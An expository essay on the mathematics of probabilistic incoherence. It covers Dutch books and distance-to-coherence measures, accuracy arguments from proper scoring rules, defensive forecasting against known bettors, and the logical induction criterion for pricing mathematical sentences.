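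The exploiter must be free to stake fractions of a ticket. De Bona and Finger give a case with four prices: 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.3 for both, and 0.2 for exactly one of them. These are incoherent because the prices of A and B should add up to twice the price of "both" plus the price of "exactly one", but the first sum is 0.6 and the second is 0.8. No Dutch book exists if each stake must be a whole ticket or nothing. With half-tickets, the exploiter can buy half of A and half of B, and sell one ticket on "both" and half a ticket on "exactly one". The ticket payouts cancel in every world, and the exploiter keeps 0.10. The Manhattan distance to coherence is also 0.10, since lowering the price of "both" to 0.2 would make the list coherent.

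An overall measure such as the Manhattan distance grows with the length of the list. A forecaster who prices a thousand unrelated claims and their negations at 0.501 each has a Manhattan distance of 2, ten times that of a forecaster who prices only one claim and its negation, at 0.6 each. The Manhattan distance is therefore best suited to comparing forecasters who price the same claims, while the sup-norm distance describes the worst contradiction in a list of any length.

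De Bona and Finger prove that no measure of incoherence can change continuously with the prices, be zero only for coherent lists, and ignore claims that belong to no minimal contradiction. Suppose the price of "Spain wins and it rains" is slightly above 0.5, the price of "Spain wins and it stays dry" is 0.5, and the price of "Spain wins" is 0.8. The first two prices contradict each other, and neither contradicts the third by itself, so the third claim belongs to no minimal contradiction. If a continuous measure ignored that claim, it would approach zero as the first price fell to 0.5, because the first two prices would become coherent. But the three together would still be clearly incoherent, because 0.5 and 0.5 do not add up to 0.8. De Bona and Finger respond by weakening the requirement to ignore such claims.

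### The accuracy argument

None of these measures gives a forecaster that cannot reach coherence a reason to get closer to it. Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but the specification is still useful because a rounder part fits its machine better. The comparison holds only if less incoherent prices are also better in some way, and the usual proposal is that they are more accurate.

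De Finetti also defined coherence in terms of accuracy. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti worried a forecaster in the betting game might choose its prices with the exploiter's opinions in mind. He therefore replaced the exploiter with a penalty, the sum of the squared differences between the prices and the truth values. A list of prices is incoherent in this sense if some other list has a lower penalty in every possible world. The same lists are coherent under both definitions.

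The reason is geometrical. The penalty of p in world v is the squared ordinary distance between the points p and v. Suppose p is incoherent, and let c be the nearest coherent list by ordinary distance. The line from c to any world v stays inside the polytope. If the angle at c between the directions to p and to v were less than 90 degrees, a short step from c towards v would lead to a coherent list closer to p, and there is none. So the angle is at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras

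|p − v|² ≥ |p − c|² + |c − v|².

Therefore, c has a lower penalty than p in every world, by at least |p − c|². In the football example, prices of 0.6 and 0.6 have a penalty of 0.52 whoever wins, and prices of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.50. The difference, 0.02, equals the squared distance between the two lists of prices.

If p is coherent, no rival can do this. A rival q has an average penalty |q − p|² higher than p's under the probability distribution that p agrees with, so q must have a higher penalty than p in at least one world.

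*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the argument to every continuous proper scoring rule, provided that the penalties for separate claims are added up. A scoring rule is proper, in the paper's sense, if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty only by stating the probability it holds. A forecaster who gives an event probability 0.6 expects a squared penalty of 0.24 if it announces 0.6, and 0.2425 if it announces 0.65. The absolute difference is not a proper penalty, because announcing 0.65 would reduce the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. For other proper rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a generalised distance called a Bregman divergence.

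The theorem does not hold for every penalty. Schervish and colleagues give discontinuous proper rules for which an incoherent list may have no coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every case. But *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the argument works under a weaker assumption than adding up penalties claim by claim.

The choice of rule does affect which coherent list is nearest. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proposes such distances for merging the forecasts of several experts and for extracting beliefs from language models. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, their combined list is incoherent because it assigns two probabilities to one event. The squared penalty gives a joint forecast of 0.7. The logarithmic penalty, which is the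 negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, gives 0.75 because it takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1 and 9. Each joint forecast is guaranteed to score better than the original pair under the penalty that produced it.

Using the guarantee may also take a lot of computation. A forecaster who assigns probability 0.1 to each possible value of a remote digit of π has a squared penalty of 0.90. The nearest coherent list assigns 1 to the correct value and has a penalty of zero, but the forecaster can find it only by working out the digit.

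### Which changes improve accuracy

A forecaster may still be able to move part of the way to coherence. Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that moving any distance along the straight line from p to its nearest coherent list reduces the incoherence and lowers the penalty in every world. Their result assumes a continuous, convex and proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty. In the football example, moving halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, gives a penalty of 0.505. In 2018 they showed that at least one way of approaching coherence makes a forecaster both more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books.

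This covers only changes in one direction. Suppose a forecaster quotes 0.9 for Spain winning and 0.3 for Spain not winning. We can compare three other lists it might adopt.

| Price of win, price of no win | Squared distance from coherence | Penalty if Spain wins | Penalty if Spain does not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 1.300 |
| 0.85, 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 1.285 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0 | 0.080 | 1.280 |
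| 0.60, 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.410 | 0.610 |

The second and third lists move from the first toward the nearest coherent list, and both have lower penalties than the first whoever wins. The last list is exactly as close to coherence as the second, but if Spain wins, its penalty is more than four times that of the first list. In that case the forecaster has become less incoherent but also less accurate, because it gave up a good opinion about Spain while removing part of the contradiction.

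An objection from 2024 starts from such cases. For every reasonable measure of accuracy, there are pairs of lists where the less incoherent one is no more accurate than the other in at least one world. De Bona and Staffel's theorem therefore cannot show that less incoherence is better in general, however far we extend the set of directions it covers. Yet people still seem to think the very incoherent list in such a pair is worse.

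The same critic offered a reply based on the accuracy that a forecaster could have guaranteed. Under the squared penalty, the coherent list c nearest to p scores better than p by at least |p − c|² in every world. No rival f can guarantee a larger advantage, because its average advantage over p under the distribution that c agrees with is |p − c|² − |f − c|², so in some world its advantage is at most |p − c|². The squared distance from coherence is therefore the largest improvement in accuracy that the forecaster could have guaranteed. The corresponding equality holds for other continuous proper rules, even if they are not convex.

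In the table, the original forecaster misses a certain improvement of 0.020, and the forecaster with prices of 0.60 and 0.50 misses only 0.005. Concluding that the second is better in some sense requires the further premise that missing less is better. In support, the critic argues that a decision-maker who passes up a certain gain of 90 units seems to choose worse than one who passes up a certain gain of one unit. But the critic does not claim to have a conclusive argument for the premise.

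The premise that less incoherence is better is plausible for grading faults, but much less plausible for choosing between forecasters. Someone who throws away 90 units can still end up richer than someone who throws away one, if the first person had much better options. Likewise, a well-informed forecaster with a large contradiction can be a better guide than an ignorant one with a small contradiction.

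Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, similarly objects to treating lower exposure to Dutch books as the practical benefit of approaching coherence. Probabilities are useful because they guide people to actions that turn out well, and the size of the best Dutch book measures this poorly. If someone offers a ticket on Spain at 0.7, a forecaster with incoherent prices of 0.9 and 0.3 should buy it by those prices, while one with coherent prices of 0.5 and 0.5 should not. If Spain wins, the incoherent forecaster has made the better decision. Konek uses proper scoring rules to measure both accuracy and practical value, and shows that some small move towards coherence is guaranteed to increase both, provided that the two rules are similar enough.

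*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic, 2021) raises a further difficulty about learning. An incoherent agent who updates by Bayes' rule can become more or less coherent depending on what it happens to observe. For example, suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.5 to Spain's best striker being fit. It prices "fit and Spain wins" at 0.3 and "fit and Spain does not win" at 0.3, which add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. It prices "unfit and Spain wins" at 0.2 and "unfit and Spain does not win" at 0.3, which correctly add up to 0.5. The sup-norm distance of the whole list from coherence is 1/30. If the forecaster learns that the striker is unfit, dividing by 0.5 gives coherent prices of 0.4 and 0.6 for the match. If it learns that he is fit, the same rule gives 0.6 and 0.6, which are 0.1 from coherence, further than the original list.

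## Choosing forecasts that a known bettor cannot beat

The measures of incoherence described so far assume the best possible bets against the forecaster, even if no real exploiter could find them. But a forecaster facing one particular exploiter, and knowing exactly how it bets, can choose prices at which that exploiter cannot gain. The forecaster can do this without knowing how the events come about. This method, called defensive forecasting, comes from game-theoretic probability, a theory that Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out in a 2001 book, building on work by Jean Ville from 1939.

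### Testing forecasts by betting

In game-theoretic probability, a bettor discredits a series of forecasts by growing rich on them without ever risking bankruptcy. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, write the simplest case as a game between the forecaster, an exploiter called Skeptic, and Reality, which is the theory's name for whatever decides the outcomes. Skeptic starts with capital K₀ = 1. In round n:

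1. The forecaster announces a probability pₙ that some event will happen.
2. Skeptic chooses a stake sₙ, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell, as before.
3. Reality announces yₙ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Skeptic may only choose stakes that keep its capital at zero or above whatever happens.

Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and Skeptic always buys half as many tickets as it has euros. A rainy day multiplies its capital by 1.25 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.75, so 21 rainy days in a row turn one euro into more than 100. If outcomes have the stated probabilities, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever grows from one euro to C is at most 1/C. A hundredfold gain is at least as strong evidence against the forecasts as a rejection at the 0.01 level in a significance test.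 Ville proved a converse, which shows that every statistical test of the forecasts has a corresponding betting strategy. For any event to which the forecaster's probabilities give less than ε, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies its capital by more than 1/ε whenever the event happens.

This game tests prices against what happens, whereas de Finetti's tests them against each other. No Dutch book is involved here, because a single price of 0.5 for rain is coherent and Skeptic would have lost money in a dry month.

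The laws of probability become statements about Skeptic's capital. Let Skeptic always stake a fixed fraction ε of its capital, with ε at most 1/2. After n rounds it has the product of the factors 1 + ε(yᵢ − pᵢ). Since ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² for such small t, a capital of at most C implies that the average of yᵢ − pᵢ is at most

ln C/(εn) + ε.

In the long run, either Skeptic gets rich or the events happen at most slightly more often than the forecasts imply. A second Skeptic who sells instead of buying gives the same bound in the other direction. Together, with smaller and smaller values of ε, the two strategies give a version of the law of large numbers.

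### Answering a bettor that has shown its hand

Defensive forecasting changes the order of play so that Skeptic moves before the forecaster. Skeptic announces a rule S(p) that gives its stake for every price p the forecaster might choose, and it gains S(p)(y − p) when the outcome is y. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose a price at which Skeptic cannot make a profit, whatever the outcome.

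If S(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster announces that price and Skeptic does not bet. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and Skeptic pays one euro each for tickets that pay out at most one euro. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic sells tickets for nothing. These are the only cases, because S is continuous and cannot change sign without crossing zero. Skeptic's capital therefore never grows, even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast.

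Vovk and colleagues call this result "very simple", and applying it takes little computation. The forecaster can find the zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 and keeping the half in which S changes sign. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. In their tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) note that an approximate zero is good enough if the approximation improves over time. The forecaster needs somewhat more computation than Skeptic because it must evaluate Skeptic's rule several times in each round.

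### Many bettors at once

The forecaster can also defend against several bettors, by treating their combined stake as the stake of a single Skeptic. Suppose one bettor holds 0.75 of the money and stakes 0.8 − p tickets per euro of its capital, because it thinks the event has probability 0.8. Another holds 0.25 and stakes 0.2 − p. Together they stake

0.75(0.8 − p) + 0.25(0.2 − p) = 0.65 − p,

so the forecaster announces 0.65. At that price the first bettor buys 0.1125 tickets and the second sells 0.1125, so in effect they trade with each other. If the event happens, the first gains 0.039 and the second loses 0.039. The first then holds 0.789 of the money, and the next forecast is 0.674. If the event does not happen, the first loses 0.073 to the second and the next forecast is 0.606.

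The forecast moves toward whichever bettor has been right, much as a Bayesian's would, and slightly different stakes make the match exact. If a bettor with probability q stakes (q − p)/(p(1 − p)) tickets per euro, the forecast is still 0.65, but the bettor's capital is multiplied by q/p when the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it does not. The bettors' shares of the total capital then change by Bayes' rule, with their starting shares as prior probabilities.

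Whatever stakes the bettors use, their total capital never exceeds the one euro they started with, and no bettor's capital can fall below zero. So no bettor can hold more than one euro, and a bettor that starts with a share w can multiply its capital by at most 1/w. For the two bettors above, these limits are 4/3 and 4. There can be infinitely many bettors, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, provided that their combined stake is still continuous.

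A bettor with a small share of the money still limits the average error, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of C. A bettor who starts with a millionth of the money can multiply it by a million, so C is a million and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. With ε at 0.01, this bettor keeps the average of y − p below 0.02 after 140,000 rounds.

The same logarithm appears when the forecaster tries to match the best of N experts. Each expert has a bettor who starts with an equal share of the money and uses the Bayesian stakes. The logarithm of the factor by which a bettor's money grows equals the forecaster's total logarithmic penalty minus the expert's. No bettor's money can grow more than N times, so the forecaster's total penalty exceeds the best expert's by at most ln N, however long the game lasts. Perdomo and Recht derive this bound, and one half as large for the squared penalty.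 For 100 experts, the two bounds are 4.6 and 2.3.

### Bettors that enforce calibration

To make the forecaster calibrated, the mixture needs bettors that bet only near particular prices. One might buy only when the forecast is near 0.7, with a stake that shrinks smoothly to zero as the forecast moves away. Its capital is bounded, so by the earlier calculation, once enough events have been priced near 0.7, they cannot have happened much more than 70% of the time. A similar bettor that sells ensures that they do not happen much less often. Vovk and colleagues mix such pairs for prices across the range from 0 to 1, and the forecaster that defends against the mixture is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes.

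Without these bettors, the method can give absurd forecasts. Suppose the only requirement is that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. Perdomo and Recht show that the forecaster can then repeat the previous day's weather, announcing 1 after each rainy day and 0 after each dry one. The total of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one, so the forecaster meets the requirement almost perfectly, even though it expresses certainty every day and is often wrong.

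Letting the width of the bettors' ranges be σ and their stakes shrink towards zero, Vovk and colleagues reduce the whole mixture to one rule. The forecaster announces a price p at which

K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + K(p, p₂)(y₂ − p₂) + … = 0,

where the sum covers all past rounds and K(p, pᵢ) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²), which is close to 1 if p is near the old forecast pᵢ and close to 0 otherwise. In other words, the forecaster looks for a price near which its past errors cancel out. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, this rule gave almost the same forecasts as Laplace's rule, which estimates a probability from the frequency so far. When the experimenters added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change. After the second they rose again, but stalled for a while around 0.5.

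A defensive forecaster's average error after T rounds is at most 1/√T. To see why, let E be the total of the past errors y − p, and let e be the new error. The square of the new total is E² + 2Ee + e². The forecaster chooses p so that 2Ee cannot be positive, and e² is at most 1, so the square grows by at most 1 per round. The total error after T rounds is therefore at most √T. After 10,000 rounds, the average error is at most 0.01. Perdomo and Recht apply the same calculation to lists of tests, with a constant that depends on the tests.

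### Levin's lemma and computable tests

Leonid Levin had found the central idea in 1976, while studying which infinite sequences count as random. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents it as the ancestor of defensive forecasting. A test of randomness in Levin's sense is a function t(ω, P) that measures how badly an outcome ω, which can be an infinite sequence, fits a probability distribution P. The average of t under P must be at most 1, so, as with Skeptic's capital, a value of C or more has probability at most 1/C. The function must also be lower semicontinuous, a weaker condition than continuity, which means that a small step away from any point may raise t suddenly but may not lower it suddenly.

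By Levin's lemma, for every such test t there is a distribution P with t(ω, P) ≤ 1 for every outcome ω. A forecaster who announces this P passes the test whatever happens.

In Vovk's proof, an imaginary opponent draws the outcome from a distribution Q. A forecaster who knew Q could keep the average of t at or below 1 by announcing Q. By a minimax theorem, some single distribution P* keeps the average at or below 1 against every Q, so the forecaster doesn't need to know Q. If Q puts all its probability on a single outcome ω, the average is t(ω, P*), so t(ω, P*) is at most 1 for every ω.

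There is also a universal test, which is at least as strict, up to a constant factor, as every test that a computer can approximate from below. When applied to this test, the lemma gives a "neutral" distribution, under which every sequence counts as random. Péter Gács proved that no computer can compute a neutral distribution, or even approximate one from above or below, so the ideal forecaster exists but cannot be run.

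If Skeptic's strategy is computable, the forecaster's can be too, for a wide class of forecasting games. The forecaster gains a usable method but gives up protection against all tests at once. Requiring continuity excludes little here, because a computable rule is normally continuous. A computer that receives p one decimal at a time may be unable to follow a discontinuous rule, such as buying below 0.5 and selling otherwise, because the digits received so far may never determine which side of 0.5 p is on.

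### Oakes' example and random forecasts

However, people do use betting rules with sharp cut-offs, and a deterministic forecaster can fail against them. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence, and Philip Dawid gave a simple version of the argument in a comment on Oakes. Suppose each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. The forecasts are then miscalibrated, and a bettor that buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents in every round. The bettor's stake jumps from 1 to −1 at 0.5, so the forecaster cannot choose a forecast that makes the stake zero.

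Even here, continuous bettors cannot beat the forecaster. Vovk and colleagues point out that its forecasts would approach 0.5, with some slightly above and some slightly below. Rounded to two decimals, they would be a long run of 0.50s, and the event would happen about half the time. An observer would need unlimited precision to notice anything wrong.

The other solution is to choose the forecast at random, provided that the outcome does not depend on the draw. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated with probability 1 on every sequence, in the strict sense that Oakes' example rules out for deterministic methods. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.4999 or 0.5001 with equal probability. The bettor buys a ticket in the first case and sells one in the second. Its average gain is 0.0001 whether or not the event happens, compared with at least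 0.5 without randomization.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) extends this to every betting strategy, including discontinuous ones. For yes-or-no events, the forecaster never needs to choose at random between more than two prices, which can be arbitrarily close together. If Skeptic still gets rich by luck, someone who bet against the randomness of the draws would have done almost as well, so the random number generator is at fault.

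The gap between the two prices must shrink toward zero as the game goes on. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proved that if the possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, Reality and Skeptic can win. Unless the random draws look suspicious, the average error on one side of 0.5 keeps returning to about Δ/4 or more. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point, which few users would mind.

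A simple way to randomize is to run a continuous defensive forecaster and round its output at random. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 would become 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.89. Perdomo and Recht show that with a suitable grid, the total error at each grid value grows no faster than about T^(2/3). The average error therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), which is slower than the 1/√T possible with continuous tests.

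### Passing a test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra's forecaster knows nothing about the process that produces the outcomes. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that such a forecaster can pass other tests besides calibration. His result covers any test on a finite series of outcomes that is announced in advance and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities were. A forecaster who knows only the test can randomize its forecasts so that it passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every series. As in Levin's lemma, an informed forecaster could pass against any given process, so by a minimax argument one random strategy passes against all of them.

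Passing an announced test is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the world. Perdomo and Recht give an extreme case, in which the forecaster must name a value each day so that the outcome is at or below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can pass without looking at any outcomes by naming the highest possible value on nine days in ten and the lowest possible value on the tenth.

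These results assume that the forecaster knows the test. If the tester keeps it secret, the forecaster has no rule S(p) to set to zero. Even a known test can be demanding, depending on the information its bettors use. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but Vovk notes that it is a poor forecast for anyone who can tell odd rounds from even ones. If the mixture includes a bettor that buys in odd rounds and sells in even ones, a constant 0.5 loses money to it every round, so the forecaster has to alternate too.

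In this way the forecaster acquires whatever its bettors know. To price Savage's remote digits of π, it would need a bettor that computes them, and it would have to run that bettor's computation itself. Perdomo and Recht stress that the forecasts are guaranteed only to be about as good as the baseline they compete with, which may itself be poor.

### Decisions and recent uses

Forecasts of this kind can still lead to good decisions. Suppose someone treats each forecast as the true probability and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Perdomo and Recht use two kinds of test to check that the forecasts predict total loss closely, one for these chosen actions and one for each fixed action the person could have taken every time. The predicted total loss of the chosen actions is no higher than that of any fixed action. If the forecasts pass both kinds of test, the actual total loss of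 the chosen actions is therefore at most slightly higher than that of any fixed action.

The total shortfall after T rounds is at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most that an outcome can change the loss from any action. If B is one euro, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is at most 283 euros, or less than three cents a round. The proof needs no assumption about the outcomes, but it does require the effect of an outcome on the loss to vary continuously with the forecast.

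*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) applies the method to boosting, the standard technique for combining many simple prediction rules into an accurate one. The forecaster faces two bettors. One looks for a simple rule that correlates with the forecaster's errors, and the other checks whether the errors correlate with the forecasts. The forecaster picks the price at which the bettors' combined stake changes sign. Its squared penalty is then nearly as low as that of the best weighted combination of the simple rules, given a limit on the size of the weights.

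If the forecaster's errors stay large, the simple rules must do little better than chance on the hard cases. This follows if we weight each round by the size of the error, |y − p|. No simple rule correlates much with the errors, so none does much better than chance on the weighted rounds. If the rules did have a clear edge on every spread-out weighting of the rounds, the forecaster's error would have to become small.

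On four real data sets, the new method had the lowest squared error on two and came close to the best on the other two. It maintained only one learner, while the boosting methods it was compared with each maintained 100 and took 20 to 66 times as long per round. These results suggest that a method designed for worst-case opponents need not be overcautious on ordinary data.

### Prices on several claims

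So far the forecaster has priced one event at a time, so coherence has hardly come up. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the theorem to lists of prices. If the forecaster's list lies outside the polytope of coherent prices, a Skeptic that bets after seeing it can win any amount in one round by scaling up a Dutch book. But if Skeptic announces a continuous betting rule beforehand, the forecaster can always choose a coherent list on which Skeptic gains nothing in any possible world. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem where the single-event proof searched for a zero.

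A forecaster that cannot work out which worlds are possible can still use this theorem by treating every assignment of true and false as possible, including the contradictory ones. The theorem then gives prices between 0 and 1 on which Skeptic cannot gain under any assignment, and so cannot gain in any world that logic allows. The prices may be incoherent, but this Skeptic cannot profit from the incoherence. Logical induction uses the same method.

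Suppose the forecaster prices "Spain wins" and "Spain does not win" before each of a long series of matches, and two bettors start with half the money each. The first values each claim at 0.6 and, per euro of its capital, stakes 0.6 minus the price on each. The second exploits only contradictions between the prices. Per euro of its capital, it stakes 1 minus their sum on each claim, so it sells both claims when they cost more than a euro together. The two bettors' stakes cancel when both prices are 0.533. These prices are incoherent because they sum to more than 1, so the second bettor earns a sure profit of about 0.4% of its capital in the first round. The first bettor pays this profit, and the forecaster loses nothing. As the second bettor's share of the money grows, the prices move towards 0.5, and after a thousand matches they are less than half a cent away.

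## Requiring that no efficient trader can profit without limit

A defensive forecaster can keep any mixture of bettors from profiting if it can compute their combined stake. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this method to mathematical claims, with a mixture containing every betting strategy computable in polynomial time. They call a forecaster that none of these strategies can exploit a logical inductor. Their standard counts only what an efficient trader could achieve over an unlimited number of days, whereas de Finetti's counts any Dutch book, including one that nobody could find.

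### Daily prices for logical claims

The forecaster prices sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A sentence might be Goldbach's conjecture, or the claim that a certain program prints 0 on input 32. On each day n, the forecaster publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A ticket on a sentence pays one euro if the sentence is true.

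Nobody can settle these tickets by looking up the truth, so the theory adds a deductive process, a program that releases a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it gives every sentence a truth value, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on that day's list true. Some plausible worlds contradict arithmetic in ways that no proof has yet revealed, and these stop being plausible as the list grows.

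A trader is a program that produces an order on each day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed polynomial in n. The order can depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but it must change continuously with them. One trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", without using the meaning of A. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the price difference. At prices of 0.5 and 0.7, it buys 0.2 tickets on A, sells 0.2 on "not not A" and makes four cents.

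Continuity matters because sentences can refer to their own prices. A sentence might, for instance, be true exactly if its price today is below 0.5. A trader that could buy it below 0.5 and sell it at 0.5 or above would profit every day, as in Oakes' example.

### What counts as exploitation

A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value its tickets would have in that world. Both the cash and the number of tickets can be negative. A trader exploits the forecaster if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The forecaster satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

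Suppose the forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never been more than five euros down, and each later purchase earns a guaranteed 50 cents. The trader's net worth therefore grows without limit, so it exploits the forecaster.

A trader can exploit the forecaster without ever learning which of its tickets will pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that nobody can prove individually, although "at least one of them is true" is a theorem. A trader buys ten tickets on the first at 0.20 and ten on the second at 0.30, for five euros in total. Once the theorem appears on the list, the tickets are worth at least ten euros in every plausible world. A trader that could keep making this purchase would exploit the forecaster.

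The lower limit excludes traders that profit by taking unlimited risks, such as doubling the stake after every loss. De Finetti's definition of exploitation is stricter in one respect, because a Dutch book has to win in every possible world. Here, the trader's net worth only has to reach higher and higher values in some plausible world or other, without falling below the limit in any of them.

### Building prices that no efficient trader can exploit

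Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, which they call a trading firm, and sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm first has to list the efficient traders. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it doesn't trade that day. The list therefore includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones. Trader k joins the market on day k, so only finitely many are active at a time.

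Next, the algorithm limits losses. For each trader, it creates versions with loss caps of one euro, two euros, three euros and so on. If an order could push a version's losses past its cap in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down. For example, if a version can lose only 0.60 euros more in some world before it reaches its cap, and the new order could lose 1.20 euros there, the algorithm halves the order. A trader that exploits the forecaster has some lower limit on its net worth, so a version with a large enough cap trades exactly like the original.

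The trading firm adds up all these orders, weighting the version of trader k with cap b by 1/2^(k+b). Even if every version loses its whole cap, the weighted losses add up to two euros, so the firm never falls more than two euros below its starting point. If any version could make unlimited profits, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them and could lose at most two euros on the other versions. So if any efficient trader exploits the forecaster, the firm does too.

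The last step is to find prices at which the firm cannot profit. The procedure takes any list of prices for the sentences in the firm's order. It adds to each price the number of tickets the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The resulting list changes continuously with the original one. A continuous map from a cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved (Brouwer's fixed-point theorem), so the procedure leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

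At these prices, the firm buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells one only if its price is 0. If its order for some sentence is 0.4 − p tickets at price p, the price settles at 0.4 and the firm doesn't trade. If its order is 1.2 − p, the price settles at 1 and the firm buys 0.2 tickets at the most they could ever return. The firm can't gain in either case in any world, even a contradictory one.

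The computer can only approximate the fixed point. It searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list for which the firm's gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ in every world. These gains add up to less than one euro over all time. The firm therefore cannot exploit the forecaster, so no efficient trader can.

The same calculation gives a limit on what each trader can win. If the version of trader k with cap b were ever worth C euros, the firm would be worth at least C/2^(k+b) − 2. The firm is never worth more than one euro, so C is at most 3 × 2^(k+b). For trader 10 with a cap of three euros, the limit is 24,576 euros, and for trader 1,000 it has more than 300 digits.

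In a sense, every logical inductor is a market of this type. Given any prices that satisfy the criterion, one can give each efficient trader a share small enough to keep their total possible gains finite, then add a trader that always takes the other side of their combined order. The added trader's losses are limited because the others' gains are, so with enough starting money it can do this forever. The market then clears at exactly the given prices.

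### Why the prices settle and become coherent

The criterion doesn't mention probability, but many of its laws follow. Each proof describes a trader that would grow rich if the law failed.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy one ticket each time the price was below 0.4 and sell it when the price rose above 0.6. Each round trip would earn at least 20 cents, and the trader would never risk more than the price of one ticket. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices cannot keep moving back and forth in this way.

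In the full proof, the trader can't switch abruptly between buying and selling at an exact price, so it buys and sells in fractions as the price passes through a band. It must also never hold more than one ticket. A trader that bought ten tickets in the first dip, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would profit on every round trip, but it wouldn't count as an exploiter under the definition because the amount it could lose in between would grow without limit.

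The limiting prices are also coherent. Haim Gaifman proved that prices agree with a probability distribution over the consistent worlds if three conditions hold: provable sentences have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and when two sentences exclude each other, the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B. Suppose the last condition failed, with prices settling at 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Once the deductive process has shown that A and B can't both be true, and the prices are close to their limits, a trader can sell a ticket on "A or B" each day and buy one on A and one on B. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps about ten cents a day. Similar traders can profit by buying provable sentences priced below 1 and selling refutable ones priced above 0.

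This trader has to start on the right day, which Garrabrant and colleagues write into its program. Nobody needs to be able to calculate that day, because the criterion covers every efficient program, including those that contain the right number by luck. A forecaster that meets the criterion is therefore protected against many traders that no one would know how to choose.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

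Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve by itself. A forecaster could price everything at 0 and raise each theorem to 1 when its proof arrived. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but its price for a theorem would be useless until the proof arrived. The more valuable results concern prices that become accurate well before the proofs arrive.

A slow program might print 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though no general proof shows that it does. For each n, the claim that it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n is still provable by running the program. The run may take millions of years, but the claim is quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any efficiently generated list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

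Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary convention. An efficient program could instead list the theorems two a day, or n² of them by day n, and the result would still apply.

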